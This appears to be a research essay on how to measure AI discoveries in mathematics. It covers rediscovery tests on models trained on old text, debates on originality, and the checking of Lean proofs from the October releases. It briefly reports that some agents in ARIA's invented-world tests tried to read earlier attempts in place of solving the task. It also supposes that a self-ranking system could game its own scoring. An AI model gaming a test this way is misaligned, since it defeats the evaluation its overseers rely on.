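Another way to measure the wave of results is to take a list of problems that mathematicians care about and count how many AI has solved. This doesn't require knowing how many problems a company tried. For example, 17 of Bloom's 68 conjectures have been solved, although that count includes solutions by people. Binder's ranking of open problems by how often papers mention them extends this approach to mathematics as a whole.

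Leech and colleagues report that the October release has apparent proofs for 90 of the "top 500" open problems, or 18%. That is about twice the model's success rate on the full 4,000, which is some evidence against the idea that it succeeded mainly on neglected questions. The evidence is weak because AI systems compiled the ranking and may have favoured problems that are easy to state, which may also suit AI. The count also doesn't measure how much computation each proof took, so a problem that needed one prompt counts the same as one that needed 10,000 agents.

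Epoch AI's *AI in math* tracks how often mathematicians acknowledge using AI in their papers. In April 2026, 4% of new mathematics preprints did so. By August the share was 25%, and 6% credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research. These figures cover far more of mathematics than the famous problems do, and they come from mathematicians rather than from the companies that sell the models.

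Part of the rise may come from more authors disclosing their use of AI. In June, between the two measurements, the International Mathematical Union endorsed the Leiden Declaration, which asks mathematicians to disclose any use of AI in their papers. Some authors who had used AI without saying so in April may have mentioned it in August, and others may still not have disclosed it.

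## Testing whether a model can rediscover what it was never shown

Announcements of AI discoveries rarely show how much of a solution came from the literature. A rediscovery test can show this because the experimenter controls the model's training data. The experimenter usually trains a model only on text from before a certain date, then gives it a problem that mathematicians solved later.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, drew wide attention to the idea in February 2026. In his version, quoted in Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*, a system learns only what people knew by 1911 and has to derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. He would count success as artificial general intelligence, a system with the full range of human mental abilities. In an earlier interview, quoted in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed*, he said he wanted such a test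 because he thought AI systems could prove existing conjectures but not invent their own.

General relativity is an all-or-nothing target, so a failure would reveal little about how much progress a system had made. *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, a 2023 essay on the forum LessWrong, explains why a target of the right difficulty is hard to find. A model that masters a newly invented game may only be blending strategies from similar games. Inventing a new field of science on request would be convincing, but according to the essay, only a system far beyond human ability could do it.

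A reply in the discussion below the essay proposes a test between these extremes. Testers would choose an obscure branch of mathematics with few practical uses, so that a model can't infer its results from text about other subjects. They would remove from the training data everything discovered there after a time T1, then guide the model in tiny steps through all the discoveries made between T1 and the present, T2. The whole distance should be too great for a single leap, so that the model could reach T2 only by turning its own earlier results into new concepts and reusing them.

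The weak point is that the guide knows where the steps lead, so a long series of well-chosen questions may contain most of the discovery. One control would be to give a second copy of the model the same questions but erase its earlier answers each time. If the second copy did equally well, the success would be due to the questions rather than to the model building on its own answers. No one seems to have published a run of the full scheme.

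### Invented structures

The same discussion contains a proposal that takes fewer resources and works with any existing model. Someone invents a new operation on familiar objects, or a new set of axioms, and asks the model to prove theorems about it that a person could prove without much difficulty.

It is hard to invent mathematics that isn't a known subject in another form. Suppose the invented operation is *a* ∗ *b* = *a* + *b* + *ab*, so that 2 ∗ 3 = 11. Because (*a* ∗ *b*) + 1 = (*a* + 1)(*b* + 1), this is ordinary multiplication with every number shifted by 1. A model that notices this can translate known theorems about multiplication instead of discovering anything. A structure less like known ones would avoid the problem, but nobody would know whether its theorems were worth proving or how hard they should be to prove.

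An invented world is new to a model only while the model can't access any record of it. ARIA (2026), a British research funding agency, tested AI agents that had to work out the hidden rules of invented worlds by experiment. In early runs, some agents could see old logs or shared folders and sometimes tried to read previous attempts instead of working out the rules.

In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues instead disguise landmark discoveries as puzzles by removing their technical vocabulary. This method also needs no retraining, but the solutions are still in the model's training text, so a model may pass because it recognised the puzzle. According to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), telling a modern model to pretend that it is an earlier year, such as 1930, doesn't reliably remove later knowledge either, especially when that knowledge is only indirectly relevant to the question. A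 clean test therefore needs a model trained from scratch.

### Models trained on old text

Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900 to see whether it could arrive at quantum mechanics and relativity. The model has 3.3 billion parameters and was trained on about 22 billion tokens, according to AI Productivity's *Can an LLM Trained Only on Pre-1900 Text Rediscover Modern Physics?* 张 (2026) reports the results in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, an article for the Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily that draws on a feature in Nature. Hla described physical observations to the model, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta, but it mostly failed and imitated the phrasing of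 old physics books.

An occasional near miss among many failures could be luck. Hla also chose the observations knowing which ones had mattered, and he gave the model Einstein's thought experiment about a person in a lift. Einstein devised it after 1900, and it contains much of the central idea of general relativity. But the failures aren't strong evidence either, because the model was tiny by current standards.

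A larger model, talkie, has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of mostly English text from before 1931. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) tested whether such models could write short programs in Python, a language that appeared six decades after the cutoff. Python is in effect an invented structure for these models, which could learn it only from a few sample programs in the prompt. Even with 100 attempts at each task, the models produced only one-line programs and small changes to the samples. In one success, talkie was given a function that moved each letter five places along the alphabet, and it wrote the reverse function by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions, but a one-character edit is weak evidence when the model has many attempts.

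Other experiments have used measurements instead of text. BBC Science Focus' *Would a modern computer be able to derive the equation E=mc2?* describes a 2009 program from Cornell University that recovered Newton's second law from the motion of a pendulum, and a 2018 program from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that found the laws of simulated worlds. Sendhil Mullainathan of MIT and his colleagues gave a model several simulated planetary systems, all governed by Newton's law of gravity. According to 张, the model came up with a different, wrong law for each. A rediscovery test in mathematics should therefore require the general theorem and its proof, since a model can learn something about individual cases without finding the rule behind them.

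### Rediscovering Turing's theorem

None of these experiments tried to rediscover a major theorem. Levine and colleagues suggest Alan Turing's 1936 paper *On Computable Numbers* as a possible target for talkie. In a 1928 logic textbook, David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann had asked whether a mechanical procedure could determine if any given statement in a certain logical language is universally valid. To answer them, Turing first had to define "mechanical procedure". He described a simple machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a finite list of rules. He then proved that no such machine can determine this for every statement.

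In its modern form, the proof starts by supposing that a machine H could always determine whether a given machine eventually stops on a given input. We could then use H to build another machine, D, which takes the description of any machine M and checks whether M stops when given its own description. D runs forever if M stops, and stops if M runs forever. When D is given its own description, it stops if and only if it runs forever, which is impossible, so H can't exist.

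To test a model on this theorem, an experimenter would have to remove a great deal from the training text.

| Material to remove | What it gives away |
|---|---|
| Turing's paper, and Alonzo Church's of the same year | The answer |
| Kurt Gödel's 1931 paper on unprovable statements | A way to make formal statements refer to themselves |
| Textbooks on logic and computing from after 1936 | The proof in its shortest form |
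| Anything about programmable computers | The idea of one machine that can carry out the rules of any other |
| Later editions of older books | Notes saying that the problem has no solution |

Later editions are especially hard to catch, because a library may list an old book under its original date even if the copy has a modern introduction or footnotes. Levine and colleagues filtered their collection with a program that looks for anachronistic word sequences, but talkie can still produce facts about the United Nations and the postwar division of Germany. Such a filter would probably catch the phrase "computer program" more easily than a modern footnote about Hilbert's problem written in the vocabulary of the 1920s.

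The collection also has the opposite fault. Hilbert and Ackermann wrote in German, so talkie may never have seen the question that Turing answered. The experimenter would then have to state it in the prompt, and the wording can help or mislead the model. "Prove that no program can decide whether every program stops" gives away the answer, the concept of a program, and the idea of asking about stopping, which is not how Turing put it. "Find a procedure that decides whether a statement is valid" is closer to the 1928 question, but it sends the model looking for a procedure that doesn't exist. "Is there such a procedure?" is fairer. Even so, the experimenter has picked this question out of all those open in 1930 because it has a known and important answer.

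The prompt's wording also determines which ability the test measures. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, argues that a language model could plausibly deduce theorems from given premises but is "structurally incapable" of the leap to new premises. His case study is general relativity, which Einstein had too little data to infer from observations. Turing made this kind of leap when he defined a machine, and then reached the contradiction by deduction. A prompt that includes the modern definitions tests only the deduction, which resembles an argument that Georg Cantor had published in 1891. Two experimenters could therefore test the same model on the same theorem with different prompts and reach opposite conclusions about whether AI can make discoveries.

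Some theorems take less invention to prove. Under the Gaussian correlation inequality, if a random point has a bell-shaped distribution and two regions are convex and symmetric about its centre, the chance that the point lands in both regions is at least the product of the two separate chances. *it's in the literature* describes how Thomas Royen, a retired statistician, proved this by realising that two standard formulas could be combined to prove a more general theorem about gamma distributions. Royen found the proof in 2014, so a model with a training cutoff at the end of 2013 could have seen the famous question and both formulas but not the answer. The prompt would only have to avoid mentioning gamma distributions. A pass would show that the model could find an overlooked connection, but not that it could invent a concept like Turing's machine.

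### Checking a cutoff

*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a way to measure leakage with questions about 2,344 historical events between 1700 and 2025. A correct answer about an event before the cutoff counts as knowledge, and a correct answer about a later event counts as leakage. But a model may have read about an event without being able to recall it, so a wrong answer doesn't prove that the training text was clean, and a model that passes this check could still have read the footnote about Hilbert's problem. The list is also biased towards events that modern models know, because a modern AI model selected them.

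*SciTBERT* (2026) shows how much care a stricter cutoff needs. It describes a separate model for each year from 2013 to 2025, each trained from scratch on scientific papers, patents and web text written by the end of that year. Each model also has its own tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. A tokenizer built from later text might treat a recent technical term as a single token, which would reveal that the term later became common. These models learn by filling in missing words and don't write proofs, so the 2013 version could not attempt Royen's theorem.

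### The cost of a strong model without later knowledge

Texts from 1930 were published in print, so software has to read scanned pages, and it makes many errors. Levine and colleagues found that training on ordinary scans was only 30% as efficient as training on the same texts typed out by people. Simple automatic corrections raised this to about 70%. The loss may well be worse for mathematics, because older scanning software struggles with complicated layouts. Newer software reads the pages more accurately but sometimes inserts modern facts.

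Modern knowledge can also get in during the further training a model needs before it can hold a conversation. The team wrote the first exercises from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias, but then used Claude to judge talkie's answers and converse with it. After this training, an earlier version wrote in numbered lists like those on modern websites.

To separate the effect of old text from the effect of size, the team trained a "modern twin" with the same design and amount of computing, but on web text. Talkie did worse than its twin on standard tests on average, although removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap in knowledge, and the two were similar in basic numeracy. The twin would also be a useful control for Turing's theorem, because if it couldn't give the proof after training on modern web pages, we could conclude nothing about rediscovery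 from talkie's failure to find it.

Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT from 2022. The models that now settle open problems are far stronger. A cutoff in 2013 or later would leave much more text, nearly all of it digital, but each cutoff would require repeating most of a leading model's training, which few organisations could afford.

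### Is the test still needed?

AI has now solved famous open problems, so rediscovery is no longer needed as evidence that AI can find new mathematics at all. A model that rediscovered the Gaussian correlation inequality today would surprise few people. Solving an open problem is also better evidence than rediscovery, because there is no published solution that could have leaked to the model.

Rediscovery could still show how much a result owes to particular earlier work. 张 reports that Mullainathan considers the disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture a real conceptual advance because the model introduced some small new abstractions. He adds that it also combined ideas already in the literature. The finished proof alone can't show how much the result depended on those ideas, but an experimenter could train one model with the relevant papers and another without them, and compare how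 often each found the argument.

Researchers can also run this test much more cheaply on existing models, since every model has a training cutoff. Alpöge in effect ran a rediscovery test in August, when he used Claude Fable to solve five of OpenAI's ten problems within a day of the announcement, too soon for Claude to have trained on the solutions. But the gap between T1 and T2 was months at most, too short to test whether a model can build a body of theory out of its own results. Researchers could widen the gap by keeping a 2026 model unchanged and asking it in 2030 to rediscover the mathematics of the years between. They would have to keep that mathematics out of the model's search tools and their own questions.

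## Counting new questions and theories instead of solved problems

People posed the Riemann hypothesis, the Erdős conjectures and the 4,000 problems that OpenAI's model attempted for the October release. Some mathematicians think finding and framing such questions is most of their work. If they are right, a count of solved problems leaves out most of mathematics, however hard the problems are.

Litt made this point in an interview that Epoch AI published before AI's first major results. He doubted that a tool really speeds up research if it helps a mathematician find "lemma 3.7" in a paper but doesn't help anyone have a good idea. In his account, new theories depend on much ordinary work. Many people work through examples and notice patterns, and eventually someone defines an object that captures those patterns.

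The mathematician David Bessis writes in *The fall of the theorem economy* that what he considers his second-best theorem took only a few pages to prove once he had the right definitions. The hard part was sensing that a theorem like it should exist and finding the concepts to express it. He never submitted the paper to a journal. He later used one of its definitions to settle a classical problem in his field, the *K*(π,1) conjecture for finite complex reflection groups, a result that made his reputation.

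Bessis follows William Thurston, who held that the product of mathematics is "clarity and understanding". Mathematicians could still judge each other by the theorems they proved, because a person who settled a famous conjecture had usually found a new concept on the way. Bessis argues that AI breaks this link because it can settle conjectures by connecting results already in the literature. He expects the stock of connections nobody has made yet, which he calls the Overhang, to be gigantic.

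Solved problems would still be useful evidence on this view. Peter Scholze, whom Bessis quotes, cares most about definitions but thinks nobody can find the right ones by pure thought. Mathematicians have to look for problems where progress requires a new concept.

### From a proof to a textbook

Tao considers solving as many problems as possible an inadequate goal. He also wants the solutions to be verified, understandable to mathematicians, and accepted and used by the community. Finally, the results must enter the definitive theory of the field, in the form that students learn, which he considers the slowest and most valuable stage. He said in a talk, summarised in Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026), that engineers and physicists go to textbooks for their mathematics.

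A count of solved problems would record the proof of the Riemann hypothesis as a single success on 20 November and would omit the later work to explain it. The proof passed the first two stages within a day. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) lists the attempts to explain it over the next ten days. Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic cut the 17 million lines of Lean to about 300,000. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo directed several AI systems in writing a 265-page exposition. Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State University used Claude to draft a 73-page account, which lists the steps it takes on trust. On 2 December, Holtz (2026) gave a short derivation in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, but it still lacks a proof of one arithmetic bound it needs.

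De Toffoli and Duede go further than Tao, who treats understanding as a stage that comes after proof. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, they define a proof as something people can share, understand and gain insight from, so Alpöge's 17 million lines do not qualify. This definition casts no doubt on the theorem, which Lean's kernel has checked.

Tao's sequence still begins with a problem that somebody has posed. He regards theory building as at least as important as problem solving, but says it needs a separate analysis.

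### What specialists said about originality

In July 2026, Epoch AI judged that even the most impressive AI contributions had applied known techniques. It said that developing new theory from scratch to solve a problem would be a significant step forward. An August essay, *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* (2026), sorted the results into counterexamples and new applications of known techniques.

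The non-sofic group that OpenAI announced in August belongs in both categories. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, the key step combined ideas from a 2016 paper and a 2019 paper. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, still called the result "creative and at the same time elementary".

Choosing a known technique for a problem can also be far from obvious. Quanta Magazine reports that the disproof of the unit distance conjecture used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics that no one had successfully applied to the problem. Erdős and later mathematicians had approached problem #1196 through probability theory, but GPT-5.4 Pro took an entirely different approach, according to Physics World.

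The October release drew stronger reactions. The blog Proofs and Prompts collected many of them in *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026). Tim Santens had thought of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, the result that excludes zeros of the zeta function from a strip of fixed width, as "complete science fiction". Xiaolei Wu found almost all the major open problems of his field in the group theory section. Roman Sauer recognised one of his favourite tricks, which replaces a geometric space with a related object from ergodic theory. The model had used it to solve two problems that, he wrote, "could not be farther apart". He called both solutions deeply creative.

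Others discussed what the release left out. Nicholas Williams pointed out that mathematicians also have to work out which conjectures are good. Henry Wilton described open problems as a resource that gives a field structure, long-term goals and a way to measure progress. If AI solves open problems faster than people pose new ones, the ability to pose good questions becomes more valuable. All these comments date from the first three days after the release, before anyone could have studied more than a few of the proofs.

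Specialists had more time to examine the quasi-Riemann proof. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that it needed no new concepts, although number theorists had expected that any proof would. Alexander Dunn of the Georgia Institute of Technology, some of whose techniques the model used, called the proof "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford University called it the most significant achievement of AI in mathematics so far. Epoch AI's description from July therefore still fitted the best result of October, even though that result was much stronger than any from before July.

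### Two proofs taken apart

The quasi-Riemann hypothesis is easiest to approach through the Möbius function. Its value is 0 for any whole number with a repeated prime factor. For other numbers, it is 1 if the number of prime factors is even and −1 if it is odd. The values for the numbers from 1 to 10 add up to −1. If the total for the numbers up to *X* grows no faster than about *X*^*θ*, the zeta function has no zeros with real part above *θ*. To prove the hypothesis, it is therefore enough to show that the 1s and −1s cancel sufficiently for this bound to hold with some *θ* below 1.

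*Proof of Quasi Riemann Hypothesis using ℚ(i)* (Ji, 2026) gives a shorter proof that replaces the cubic Gauss sums in OpenAI's original with quartic ones. It reaches only *θ* = 599/600, compared with OpenAI's 7/8, but its ingredients are easier to separate.

| Ingredient | What it contributes | Known or new |
|---|---|---|
| Gauss sums, which add up weighted points on a circle | Their squares contain a version of the Möbius function | Known |
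| Poisson summation | Turns a sum over numbers into a sum over frequencies | Known |
| A functional equation for series built from Gauss sums | Helps to show that a certain large sum is small | Known; Ji cites David, Dunn, Hamieh and Lin |
| A zero-density bound | Limits how many related functions can have zeros far to the right | Known; due to de Faveri |
| Estimating the large sum in a second way | Shows that it contains the Möbius total, which must then be small too | Familiar as a strategy; the combination is new |

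The announced proof of the full Riemann hypothesis uses much more machinery. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online atlas by Bartosz Naskręcki, divides the proof into one hard estimate about primes and two well-understood steps that derive the theorem from that estimate.

The hard estimate developed from an argument by Sergei Stepanov about equations over finite fields. To show that an equation has few solutions, Stepanov constructed a polynomial that vanishes many times over at each of them. If the polynomial has degree *D* and vanishes *m* times at each solution, there are at most *D*/*m* solutions, so a large *m* gives a strong bound. But vanishing many times over involves derivatives, which whole numbers don't have.

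The new proof uses a long chain of theta lifts for the same purpose. A theta lift turns one highly symmetric function into another, and number theorists have used them for decades. The proof also uses established tools from the study of Galois representations. The new parts seem to be the chain itself and some simple ideas from Fourier analysis, which Alpöge and Claude first used in an easier setting. For a sum over primes up to *x*, the chain has about √*x* lifts, a length Claude suggested.

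This list may change, because mathematicians are still trying to understand the proof. According to McBurnett, Kevin Buzzard said in November that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Alpöge thinks the real lesson is that mathematics still lacks the right concepts. The long chain may be a clumsy version of a simple object that nobody has defined yet. If a person later defines that object, it will be hard to say how much of the concept came from Claude.

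### Is all mathematics recombination?

Perhaps people also only recombine existing ideas. Mathematicians understood slopes and areas before anyone invented calculus, and Descartes created coordinate geometry by connecting algebra with geometry. The definition Bessis is proudest of turned out to be essentially equivalent to a construction in another branch of mathematics. Even Litt sees a continuum between old and new techniques, and says a new one is arguably a hundred known things combined.

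On this view, the originality of a piece of mathematics depends on how much it changes the ideas it starts from. Checking that a known theorem applies to a known object changes almost nothing. Calculus changed the ideas of slope and area so much that later mathematicians could use it without thinking about where it came from. The quasi-Riemann proof falls between these extremes. It connects old tools in a way that experts had not foreseen, but it doesn't produce a new object that mathematicians can use independently of those tools.

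Dismissing an AI proof as "only recombination" would be unfair unless the critic had said in advance what would count as more than recombination, because a reader can trace the steps of any finished proof back to earlier mathematics.

Litt said in advance that he would accept an interesting new definition, a conjecture about a new phenomenon, a new theory, or a technique that he recognised as new. Epoch AI would require new theory that an AI system developed to solve a problem.

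It is harder to say what would change the minds of people who think novelty is a matter of degree, because they can always point to earlier ideas that a new one builds on. One example would be AI systems failing to solve a problem with the whole literature and a large budget, then the same systems solving it quickly once a person introduces a new definition. The person would have taken a step that the systems did not reach by recombining existing ideas.

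The quasi-Riemann proof also weakens the assumption, which both sides might share, that very hard problems need new concepts. Litt presumed that proving the Riemann hypothesis would involve objects and theories that did not yet exist. If old tools can settle problems like these, proving a famous theorem is poor evidence that the prover, human or machine, invented new concepts.

### Later use

One way to measure the value of an AI-made idea is to count how often other mathematicians use it. For theorems, the first data are available within days. *Improved zero-free half-planes for the quasi-Riemann hypothesis* (2026) keeps the exact formulas of OpenAI's proof and lowers the boundary below 7/8. Six days after the release, Thorner (2026), in *A quasi-Riemann hypothesis for Dedekind zeta functions*, proved a similar theorem for every number field by following the strategy of recent work on Artin's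 primitive root conjecture.

Citations can accumulate without anyone learning from the proof. *A conditional bound Λ ≤ 0.13963 for the de Bruijn–Newman constant* (2026) assumes OpenAI's theorem and states that the theorem's proof had not been examined. The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to Λ being at most 0, so Alpöge's proof soon made the new bound obsolete. Thorner generated his proofs with the AI system AxiomProver. As such papers become more common, AI systems could cite many of each other's theorems while few people read them.

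These papers also show the use of a theorem rather than a new concept. A definition may take years to spread and decades to reach textbooks, and even then it may not be new. In the late 1990s, Simon Colton's program HR defined refactorable numbers, which are divisible by the number of their divisors. For example, 9 is divisible by 3 and has three divisors (1, 3 and 9). Mathematicians went on to prove theorems about these numbers, but two others had already defined them under another name in 1990.

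### Scoring the proof itself

A score calculated automatically from the proof would avoid the wait. *Proof Perplexity* (Das and Banerjee, 2026) proposes one for proofs in Lean. The score depends on whether an automated prover can recover each step from Mathlib and the earlier steps, and whether the step resembles the material in some area of Mathlib. A step that does badly on either test counts as surprising, and larger steps have more weight in the total.

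Das and Banerjee tried the score on Claude's proof that more than two-thirds of the zeta function's zeros lie on the critical line. Steps with 96% of the total weight were rated surprising, which can't mean 96% of the proof was new. Von Neumann's trace inequality, from 1937, received the highest possible score because nobody had yet added it to Mathlib. They accept that the score measures what a prover can't recover from Mathlib and does not count new ideas.

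The weights are also a problem. Anthropic's own report identifies a rank–trace inequality, which limits how many large eigenvalues a certain matrix can have, as the proof's new analytic idea. The score marks this step as surprising, but a step about the derivative of an integral has about 430,000 times as much weight, so the main idea hardly affects the total. The automated prover could also largely rebuild the inequality's proof from Mathlib. The hard part may have been thinking of the inequality, as Litt says of crucial lemmas.

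Das and Banerjee also describe PriorProof, a measure that compares a proof with Mathlib as it stood before the quarter in which the proof appeared. An unusual approach scores lower in later proofs as others adopt it. PriorProof could therefore record both novelty and later use, though only for mathematics that someone has added to Mathlib.

Another possible measure is the number of distinct proofs a system finds for the same theorem. GPT-6 Astra, for example, found more than one proof for Erdős #126. The proofs are available as soon as the runs finish, but experts must then decide which ones really differ. Ji replaced cubic Gauss sums with quartic ones, which could count as a new proof or as a variation on OpenAI's. A system could also inflate its count with needlessly roundabout proofs.

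### Questions that AI poses

Conjectures that other people take up would be more direct evidence that a system can find good questions. Programs have had some success at this for decades. Graffiti, a program from the 1980s, conjectured that the average distance between points in a connected network is never more than the size of the largest set of points with no direct links between them. Fan Chung proved this in 1988. One successful conjecture would therefore be little evidence of progress, and a useful measure would also need to include how many conjectures the system produced and how much people filtered them.

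It could take years to see whether people work on a conjecture, and even then their interest could be a misleading measure of its value. Mathematicians may work on a question because an AI system posed it, or ignore a good one because they have too many others to read. A question that another AI system settles within hours may never attract any human work.

Ratings by specialists would be faster. First Proof's organisers could adapt their refereeing so that specialists receive a mixture of questions from people and AI systems, without knowing the source of each, and rate how much they would like to know the answers. The ratings would reflect specialists' taste at the time, so they could undervalue a question whose importance becomes clear only after someone has built a theory around it.

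### Systems that set their own problems

Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics*, propose ten criteria for a system that does mathematics by itself. The system should come up with its own theorems and definitions, prove the theorems, choose a few results as its discoveries, and explain why it chose them. It should then add these discoveries to its knowledge and repeat the process, making new discoveries in every round. The discoveries have to be new only to the system, so rediscovering known mathematics would count.

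Choosing among results is essential because true statements are easy to produce. Suppose a system starts with ten true statements, joins every pair with "and", and does the same with the results in each new round. After five rounds, it has about 10³² true statements but no discoveries. Barkeshli and colleagues suggest that a system could rank a theorem by how much it shortens other proofs, or a definition by how useful it is in stating other results.

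Such a run would show whether a system can keep building on its own work, which no list of posed problems can test. It might take only days of computing, but people would need much longer to judge the results. A system that ranks its theorems by how much they shorten proofs may also learn to produce theorems that score well but interest nobody. Tao makes the same point about mathematics in general, citing Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

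Barkeshli and colleagues therefore also require independent checks on the choice of discoveries, including human evaluation. They had several leading AI models rate existing systems against the ten criteria. These ratings come from AI models and apply to whole systems, so they don't show whether mathematicians would want to work on the questions.

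## Judging a discovery in a field the evaluator does not know

Barkeshli and colleagues want people to check which results an AI system counts as discoveries, but few people know any one field well enough to do so. A research funder or a journalist usually can't judge a new theorem, and neither can a number theorist if the theorem is in group theory. They need to know whether the proof is correct, whether it proves the theorem announced, whether the result is new, and whether it matters. A computer can now settle the first question almost by itself, but it helps much less with the other three.

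### Is the proof correct?

An outsider is unlikely to find an error in a research proof by reading it. AI proofs may be especially hard to check this way. Scientific American describes a declaration in which mathematicians warn that AI makes subtle errors and suggest giving its proofs extra scrutiny.

An evaluator can check a Lean proof by computer without reading the argument, but running the check can take a lot of memory. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blogger who works with Lean describes Anthropic's request to look at its 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The blogger's computer ran out of memory, and the check succeeded only on a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, to which Anthropic gave temporary access. Lean has also had a soundness bug, a fault that can let a false proof pass.

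Benjamin Friedman of the Université du Québec à Montréal argues in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that believing a theorem because Lean accepted it is basically an appeal to authority. He believes such theorems, but he wouldn't say he knows that OpenAI's results are true until he has studied them and convinced himself. By that standard, mathematicians don't know most of the published theorems they use either. Lean's authority is at least easy to test, since anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the check.

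More than half of the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released in October came without Lean code, and the first serious errors turned up among these. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew the three manuscripts less than 24 hours after the release. According to 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026), a sign error broke an argument in one, and the other two failed because they relied on a related construction. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, in which it repaired proofs, corrected statements, clarified assumptions and dependencies, and updated a citation. Leech and colleagues consider repairs like these normal in frontier mathematics.

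Of the roughly 400 manuscripts without Lean code, three were withdrawn, which is less than 1%, and Xena's count was still three on 12 November. This low rate is less reassuring because we don't know how many of the others a specialist had read by then.

The sign error also shows how one mistake can invalidate several papers. Another result in the release is that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, whether it has a solution in fractions. The 62-page proof depends on two other new results from the release, and no one had confirmed either when Leech and colleagues wrote. A specialist who found no fault in the proof would still not know whether the theorem was true.

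### Is it the theorem that was announced?

Xena gives a two-line example of a faulty formal statement in Lean. The example states that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* when *a*, *b*, *c* and *n* are natural numbers and *n* is at least 3. This looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, but Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false.

That slip is fairly harmless, because nobody can prove a false statement. Slips that make a theorem easier to prove are more dangerous. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026), on a long proof from quantum complexity theory, lists extra assumptions, changed quantifiers and weakened conclusions. In Fermat's theorem, a changed quantifier could turn "for every *n*" into "for some *n*". The kernel would then accept a proof of the case *n* = 3, which mathematicians proved in the 18th century. But some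 extra assumptions are legitimate because they make explicit what a paper leaves unsaid, so a program that rejected every difference would also reject good translations.

The quasi-Riemann hypothesis is an easy case. The claim is that *ζ*(*s*) ≠ 0 whenever the real part of *s* is greater than 7/8. According to Leech and colleagues, the Lean statement is nine lines long and uses `riemannZeta`, the definition of the zeta function in Mathlib. A reader has to check the number 7/8, the direction of the inequality, and whether the claim covers every such *s*.

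The one subtlety is at *s* = 1, where the zeta function is infinite. Lean requires a function to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib gives *ζ*(1) a conventional value of about −0.98, which causes no problem here because it isn't zero. People reviewed the definition when it entered Mathlib, and OpenAI's model could not adjust it to suit the proof. A mathematician from another field who knows some Lean could probably check the statement in an afternoon, although the written proof is 199 pages long.

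The classification of finite simple groups is much harder to check. Simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, and the theorem lists them as several infinite families and 26 exceptions, called sporadic groups. The start-up Axiom Math has announced a Lean proof. The final statement takes only a few lines, but its meaning depends on about 5,600 lines of an AI-generated library, which defines the many sporadic groups not yet in Mathlib. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups carefully.

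That author considers the proof by Axiom's system by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. If the definition of the Monster, the largest sporadic group, mistakenly described some other group, the real Monster would be missing from the list, the theorem would be false, and no valid proof could exist. But the proof can't rule out a definition so loose that it lets in groups that don't belong, because that would make the theorem easier to prove and the kernel would still accept the proof.

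Long definitions can be a problem even before anyone has a proof. A proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, one of the Millennium Prize problems, relies on more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib. Good organisation can reduce the work. The project described in *Formalizing Carleson's Theorem in Lean* (2026), about a theorem on Fourier series, puts its main statements and all the definitions they need in one 170-line file, less than a hundredth of the project's total length. Comparator then confirms that the theorem proved is the one in that file.

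### What people have checked since October

By Xena's estimate, about 45% of the October papers came with some Lean code, but the code often proves less than the paper. Of 290 theorems with Lean code, around 38 have code that does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is only the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI had not claimed that the code proved more, and Xena's author suspects that OpenAI published before some of the formalisations were complete.

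That leaves about 250 theorems whose Lean statements could match the papers. As of 12 November, nobody had checked them systematically, although Xena's author had no reason to expect failures. Martin Vechev's group at ETH Zürich has since audited a range of AI-generated mathematics. *Millennium Prize Problems Status Update* (Cole, 2026) reports that the group found inconsistencies across publications from OpenAI and Axiom Math and 29 other AI-assisted proofs. The problem therefore extends beyond one company, but the audit doesn't show how often it makes a theorem wrong.

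In several cases, the paper described one method and the code used another. Leonardo de Moura, who co-founded the Lean FRO, told Cole that mistakes in stating problems are serious. He is less concerned about differences in the argument if the solution is still correct.

OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result has a written proof and a Lean proof, and *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows that the two do not correspond. If the Lean statement states the theorem correctly, the theorem is still true. But the Lean check isn't evidence that the written argument works, and the written argument is what people would learn from.

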